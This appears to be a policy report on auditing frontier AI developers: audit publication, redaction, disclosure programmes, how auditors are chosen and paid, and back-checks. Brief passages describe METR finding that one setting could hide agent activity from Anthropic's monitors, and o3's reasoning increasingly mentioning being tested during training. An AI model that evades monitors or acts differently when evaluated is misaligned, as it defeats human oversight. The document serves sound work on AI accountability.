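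In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
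| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, although neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

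Buolamwini and Gebru chose the named companies partly for their market share, not by lot. There are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so it is impossible to tell whether those two improved more slowly or started out worse. General progress in the technology does not convincingly explain the difference, though, because the overall error rates of Amazon (8.7%) and Kairos (6.6%) in 2018 were still within the range of the named companies' rates a year earlier (6.2% to 12.1%). The audit probably sped up the improvements, but a comparison of five companies cannot show by how much.

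In their second test, Raji and Buolamwini also corrected a company's own account. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

Later evidence suggests that the companies fixed mainly what the auditors had tested. *Saving Face* (2020) compared several facial-analysis tasks on a new set of photographs. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task for which public audits had already criticised both companies. The improvement therefore carried over to new faces but perhaps not to other tasks. In 2019 a US government study found that face-matching software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. That study covered many other companies' products, so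 it is weak evidence of how the named companies responded, but it shows how much a narrow audit can miss.

Gender Shades compared competitors publicly, which gave each a reason not to be the last to improve. Audits of frontier developers could do the same by publishing results on a common scale. Auditors could announce a test's subject, such as help with cyberattacks, but change the tasks each time to discourage companies from improving only on the tasks tested.

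### Five ways to publish

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full public report | Anyone can check the reasoning | May reveal security flaws, trade secrets and test questions |
| Summary or redacted report | Customers and investors learn the conclusions | Readers can't judge what is missing |
| Full report to a regulator only | Someone with legal powers sees everything | The regulator may be inattentive or under political pressure |
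| Delayed release | The company has time to fix problems | People rely on an unsafe system in the meantime |
| Publication of the audit's terms | Readers learn what the auditor could see and say | Reveals no findings |

These options work best together. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators, and a lightly redacted version to other employees and government bodies. The public would get a summary, along with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Such a statement would have been useful for Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version left out the uncertainty in the private one.

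*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds a separate level of disclosure for business customers. A company that uses a frontier model would learn how the model performs in its own setting without receiving the developer's trade secrets. A bank, for example, may need to know how often a model mishandles customer data but not how the developer trained it.

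Reporting only to a regulator puts a lot of trust in one office. Gujarat's regulator received pollution audits for years and only skimmed them. A regulator may also lack political independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes how officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the US Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers may also favour one government's evaluators over another's. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

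Delaying publication can encourage companies to fix problems. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, doesn't publish the defects it finds if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A year is too long for frontier AI, where Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. An AI auditor could instead disclose immediately that it had found a serious flaw, but withhold the technical details until the developer fixed it or a deadline of perhaps 90 days passed. Without a deadline, the developer could keep the details secret by never fixing the flaw.

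A developer gives up little by publishing the terms of an audit. Most assessments take place under confidential contracts, and some developers do not name their evaluators, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. Readers need to know who paid, what the auditor could examine, what it asked for but did not get, and who made the final decision on redactions. If the terms are published before the audit begins, neither side can narrow it unnoticed when it starts to go badly.

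Governments can keep terms secret too. Before the White House accord, the Trump administration declined to publish its voluntary AI security framework. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release.

### Who should control redaction

There are good reasons to keep parts of an audit secret. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, it found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it never reached the monitors. Anyone who read about such a flaw before the company fixed it could exploit it. Details of training methods can help competitors, and even the answers to a biology test may be dangerous.

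Test questions also lose their value if developers can train models on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' tests without permission. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in the tests to help detect later whether a model had been trained on them. Here the auditor has to keep the tests secret from the auditee, so letting the auditee control redaction would not help.

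Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One proposal would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but also make companies harder to compare and stretch a small supply of experts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts to reports to protect confidential information.

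Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider valuable can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. An audited company that decides alone what to remove can therefore misuse a legitimate reason for secrecy to hide evidence of risk, and outsiders will find it hard to tell.

Suppose an audit produces 100 findings, of which 20 are unfavourable, and any 20 of the 100 have to stay secret. If a neutral person removes a fifth of each kind, readers see 16 unfavourable findings out of 80, which is the true share of 20%. If the company removes 15 unfavourable findings and 5 favourable ones, readers see 5 unfavourable findings out of 80, or about 6%. The two reports are the same length and contain only true statements.

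A fairer procedure would let the company propose redactions and leave the decision to someone else:

1. The company reads a draft, corrects factual errors and marks what it wants removed, with a reason for each passage.
2. The auditor accepts the redactions that protect security, privacy or genuine trade secrets, and rejects those that merely avoid embarrassment.
3. An arbitrator with access to the full text settles disagreements quickly, so that a dispute can't hold up the whole report.
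4. The published report states how much is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.

Charnock and colleagues support giving the developer a narrow right to redact, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and flags important omissions. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that a panel of experts handle disputes over the findings themselves and that unresolved issues stay visible in the record. METR's agreement with Anthropic already allowed METR to tell readers that evidence was missing, but not to appeal against its removal.

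### What users and researchers can report

Labourers in Andhra Pradesh caught false wage records because they knew what they had earned. AI users are in a similar position when a chatbot gives them dangerous advice or a program locks them out of an account. *Saving Face* mentions transgender Uber drivers who lost access to their accounts because facial-analysis software failed to recognise them. A test of average accuracy could easily have missed this problem.

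Users cannot report what they never encounter, such as a dangerous ability that nobody has asked the model to use, or a model that only the developer's staff can access. A problem that was visible during training may also be hidden in the final version. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% later. Outsiders would have needed access to the intermediate versions to see this change. Employees can see these problems, so a protected channel from staff to auditors would uncover more of them than a public complaints page.

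Outside researchers can go further than ordinary users by testing a product systematically. Repeated outside audits showed that Facebook still discriminated in who saw job and housing advertisements after it said it would stop. But this work carries legal risks. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertisements, and how Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, subpoenaed civil-society groups that had scrutinised it.

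Software security offers a model for handling such reports. Many companies publish rules for testing their products, provide an address for reporting flaws and promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Some also pay for useful reports through programs called bug bounties. Twitter once ran a bounty for finding bias in its algorithms, and researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League have published a report on how to extend the idea to other algorithmic harms.

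In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and co-authors propose a similar system for general-purpose AI. They want a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of harm and protect researchers legally, and a way to share each report with everyone the flaw affects. Sharing matters because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

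Legal protection for researchers, often called a safe harbour, needs limits. Brundage and colleagues would protect people who test in good faith, disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse what they find. The protection would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, since a company can stop a researcher's work by closing their account. Developers could promise most of this in their terms of service without a new law. Brundage and colleagues also see a case for protecting auditors, who may turn down the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

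### Using complaints to direct audits

Reports become more useful when someone collects them in one place. US agencies already keep databases of problems with drugs, medical devices, aircraft and software. Raji and colleagues propose a national database for algorithms, which regulators could use to pick audit targets. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports, so it is more likely to include dramatic failures than routine ones.

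Even complaints from non-experts can be informative. Complaints about US nursing homes predicted the homes' later inspection results, and one study found that reports to a US vaccine database predicted real safety problems. Reports are most reliable when they come from people with good information. For example, taxpayers are much more honest about income that a bank or employer also reports.

But some people complain less than others about the same problem. Residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods in the US are less likely to report bad streets to city hotlines. The direction of the bias is not always predictable. Early complaints to the US consumer-finance regulator came, if anything, more often from minority neighbourhoods, but later research found the opposite.

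Suppose a lending program wrongly rejects 100 people in each of two districts, and ten complain in the first district but only two in the second. The regulator might then send five times as many auditors to the first district, although the harm is equal. Dividing complaints by the number of applicants would not correct this, because the districts differ in people's willingness to complain, not in size.

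If the regulator rechecked a small random sample of rejections, such as 200 in each district, it would find similar error rates and learn that the lack of complaints from the second district did not mean people there were satisfied. It could then give complaints from that district more weight and publicise the hotline there.

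## Who should choose, pay and check AI auditors

Rules on publication do little good if the auditor has a reason to be lenient with the company. Stan reports that under the White House accord, each of the six companies hires its own auditor. Factories in Gujarat also hired their own auditors before the experiment there, and those auditors filed many false readings.

AI auditing could adopt two parts of the Gujarat reform with few changes: assignment of auditors by an outside party and payment from a common pool. Back-checks and pay for accuracy are harder to copy because the right answer to a question about an AI system is often unclear.

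### What makes auditors lenient

Raji and colleagues gathered studies of auditors in many industries, and several examine whether selling other services to clients makes audits worse. Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many people blame Andersen's fear of losing the client for accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Causholli and colleagues found in 2014 that financial auditors did worse work for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later. Car emissions stations with more to sell to drivers were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But one study found that the hope of extra business did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

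Other studies show that car owners tend to choose lenient inspectors when they can, and that inspection stations lose customers when they fail cars. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and accounting.

The evidence on tenure is more mixed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But auditors need time to learn how a company works, and at an AI developer that could take months. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to rotate. One study found few benefits from this, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner took over.

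Auditors were not randomly assigned in most of these studies, so lenient auditors may have had different clients from strict ones. The results on choice and payment are still in the same direction as the Gujarat trial's. Yet among the third-party audit schemes that Raji and colleagues compared, the auditee chose and paid the auditor in all six that use private firms, and the regulator did so only in the four that use public inspectors.

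AI evaluators' side business is already an issue. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that Accenture, one of its evaluators, helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fee, but if its other work relies on Anthropic's models, a harsh report could hurt Accenture's sales. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

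### The case for company choice

A developer knows which evaluators understand its systems, and it can hire one quickly before a release, whereas an assignment office might take weeks. The developer's staff may also speak more freely to evaluators they trust with the company's secrets.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, expects verifiers to compete. They would build up track records, and developers would avoid those that are slow, incompetent or expensive. The idea draws on a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach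 them.

However, competition pushes verifiers to offer whatever the developers paying them want, which may include leniency as well as speed. Licensing helps only if the licensing office notices which verifiers are too lenient.

AI companies have chosen respectable evaluators so far. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four but notes that they will get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. But these companies volunteered, and a volunteer gains credibility by picking a respected evaluator. If audits become compulsory, companies that never wanted one will also be choosing their evaluators.

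### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues argue that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Other professions often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose fees came equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each, exceeding both limits.

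They list several alternatives, and each has a weakness.

| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | They care only about losses they cover |
| A pool run by a regulator | The developer has no control over the fee | It probably needs a law, and a regulator that can resist political pressure |
| Business customers | They rely on the systems | Each would rather let the others pay |
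| An industry-wide levy | Companies could start one without a law | Companies may control the body that runs it |

Donors already pay for much of this work, but they can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the forum's standard for evaluations, allows evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

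Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these models, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They call for urgent research and want to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

With less than a month to go, companies have changed what they say more than what they do. In September Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system. It also said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It is still paying Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That investment could train many new auditors, but a developer's money would be paying for the training. The accord has no pooled fund, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers pay the auditors who check each year whether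 those developers follow their own safety frameworks.

### How a pool could work

A law could create a pool, or the six accord companies could agree by contract to pay an independent trustee. It might work as follows:

1. Each developer pays a fixed share of its spending on AI development, whatever the auditors find.
2. The pool's administrator sets a fee that covers a thorough audit, so that auditors do not compete by doing less.
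3. The administrator removes auditors with conflicts of interest and draws one of the rest by lot.
4. The auditor signs a contract with the administrator, and the developer cannot end it.

The levy could be small. The FRONTIER Act's top tier covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise at least $10 million from each developer over the three years, so six developers would provide at least $20 million a year. That would pay for 60 auditors at about $330,000 each.

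Collecting the money, which the Gujarat experiment did not test, could be harder. The registration fee in the House of Representatives bill could serve as a template. A large developer that had not paid it could not legally operate a frontier model, and would face a fine of $10,000 a day. That fine comes to only $3.65 million a year, so a developer that owed a larger levy might prefer to pay the fine. The administrator would therefore also need the power to recover the unpaid levy.

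### When few auditors qualify

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI safety, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Many have ties to developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the movement of people and money between evaluators, charities and AI companies. The head of Guidelight, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

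Security rules would further reduce the number of eligible auditors. An auditor who tests whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may need a government clearance, which would exclude many academics and foreign organizations. Suppose twelve organizations have the skills for an audit. If four have conflicts of interest with the developer, three more lack clearance and another two are busy, only three remain in the draw.

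Splitting the work between auditors would help. If only one part of an audit involves classified information, the administrator can draw a lead auditor at random from the longer list and a cleared specialist from the shorter one. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no stake in the company. They also suggest training university researchers to join audits. If only one organization can do the job, a draw is pointless, but the pool can still pay that organization and hold the contract.

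Developers might accept an assigned auditor more readily if they had some say in the choice. How much say they have matters a great deal. Suppose four of the twelve auditors are lenient, and the developer knows which. The table shows its chance of getting a lenient one.

| Rule | Chance of a lenient auditor |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses freely | 100% |
| The administrator draws three names and the developer picks one | 75% |
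| The administrator draws three names, the developer rejects one, and a second draw decides between the other two | 49% |
| The administrator draws one name | 33% |

Letting a developer pick its auditor from a shortlist of three loses most of the benefit of choosing the auditor at random. Allowing the developer to reject one name loses less of that benefit, and it can still avoid an auditor it has good reason to distrust.

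### Two auditors on one claim

The administrator could assign two auditors to the same claim and keep their findings separate until both have finished. An auditor tempted to leave something out would know that the other might report it. The overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how much both have missed:

estimated total flaws = (flaws A found × flaws B found) ÷ flaws both found

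If auditor A finds 12 flaws, auditor B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the auditors have found 16, so about four probably remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to notice the same easy flaws, which is likely if they use similar tests.

Doing every audit twice would use up scarce experts. It makes more sense to have a second auditor check the claims that matter most to a developer's risk report, plus a few others chosen at random.

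### Dependence on access

Brundage and colleagues warn that even assessors that take no money from a developer may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's role at any time. An assessor may still publish criticism, as METR did, but readers cannot see what it decided to leave out.

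Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. He adds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right to see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. But developers would still choose their verifiers, so they might not rehire one that used this right aggressively. Keeping the right of access but assigning verifiers by lot would solve this problem, since a developer would have to admit whichever verifier was drawn, including one that had criticised it before.

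### Where back-checks can work

In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same boiler's smoke and expect a broadly similar reading, but many questions about AI have no agreed measurement to repeat. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework on this ground, because the third-party audits it calls for rely on methods not yet developed. A second tester who finds a more dangerous ability may just be better at eliciting it. Broad judgements are even harder to check. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so a second auditor could honestly reach a very different figure.

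The system may also have changed by the time the second team arrives. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. To make a test repeatable, the developer has to keep a frozen copy of the model, its settings and the software around it.

Even a frozen model can answer the same question differently each time, so a back-checker has to allow for chance. Suppose the auditor reports that the model refused a share p₁ of n₁ dangerous requests, and the back-checker measures p₂ with n₂ similar requests. A gap deserves an explanation if it is larger than

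1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

If the auditor reports 95% and the back-checker gets 90%, the gap is 5 percentage points. With 400 requests each, the margin of error is 3.6 points, so the gap is suspicious. With 100 each, the margin is 7.3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

An overseer could also plant flaws and see whether the auditor finds them, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. It might disable a monitor in an isolated copy of the developer's system, or add faulty safety records to the files. If the auditor finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. This would directly estimate d, the chance that an audit finds a violation, in the deterrence condition. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, though. The developer's staff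 would also probably have to help plant them, and could warn the auditor.

Old records are the easiest to recheck because they do not change. If an auditor wrongly approved 5% of a large set of records, a second team that re-examined 60 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The FRONTIER Act would require developers and verifiers to keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years. It would also let a federal official order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

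### Paying for accuracy

A pool can reward accuracy only where a back-check can clearly show whether the auditor was right. It could pay auditors for each planted flaw they find and deduct money for each false alarm. Paying for every problem reported would encourage auditors to pad their reports with trivial problems. Paying two auditors when their reports agree would be worse, since each would try to guess what the other would write.

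The pool should fund the bonus for accuracy, because a developer that controlled it could use it to reward favorable findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings. Read strictly, that would forbid even an accuracy bonus, so the pool would need an exception to pay one.

The FRONTIER Act relies on a penalty instead. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate recommendation. The penalty would apply to missed dangers but not to false alarms, so a verifier would have a reason to list every weakness it can think of. It may also take a disaster to show that a verifier was wrong.

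### Inspecting the auditors

Someone has to organize back-checks and act on the results. In *Schellman CEO*, a commentary on the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect auditors. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies. The two groups may differ in other ways. Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, with the power to require rotation, ban side business and discipline auditors.

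Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body to oversee auditors. It would need government approval for its standards but could pay more than government salaries. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation, and it could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Several governments would appoint its board members, many of them from outside AI and auditing, so that no single government or industry could control it. In the meantime, they suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund public reviews of audit quality, including how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

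Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes this office in a single line of its definitions, yet gives it 180 days to write most of the rules.

A government official might also favour some auditors for political reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Assigning auditors by lot would stop an official from choosing a particular company's auditor, but whoever grants the licences would still decide which auditors enter the draw. As an outside check, the bill would have the head of Congress's audit agency report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry (Rep. Trahan's office,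 *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).
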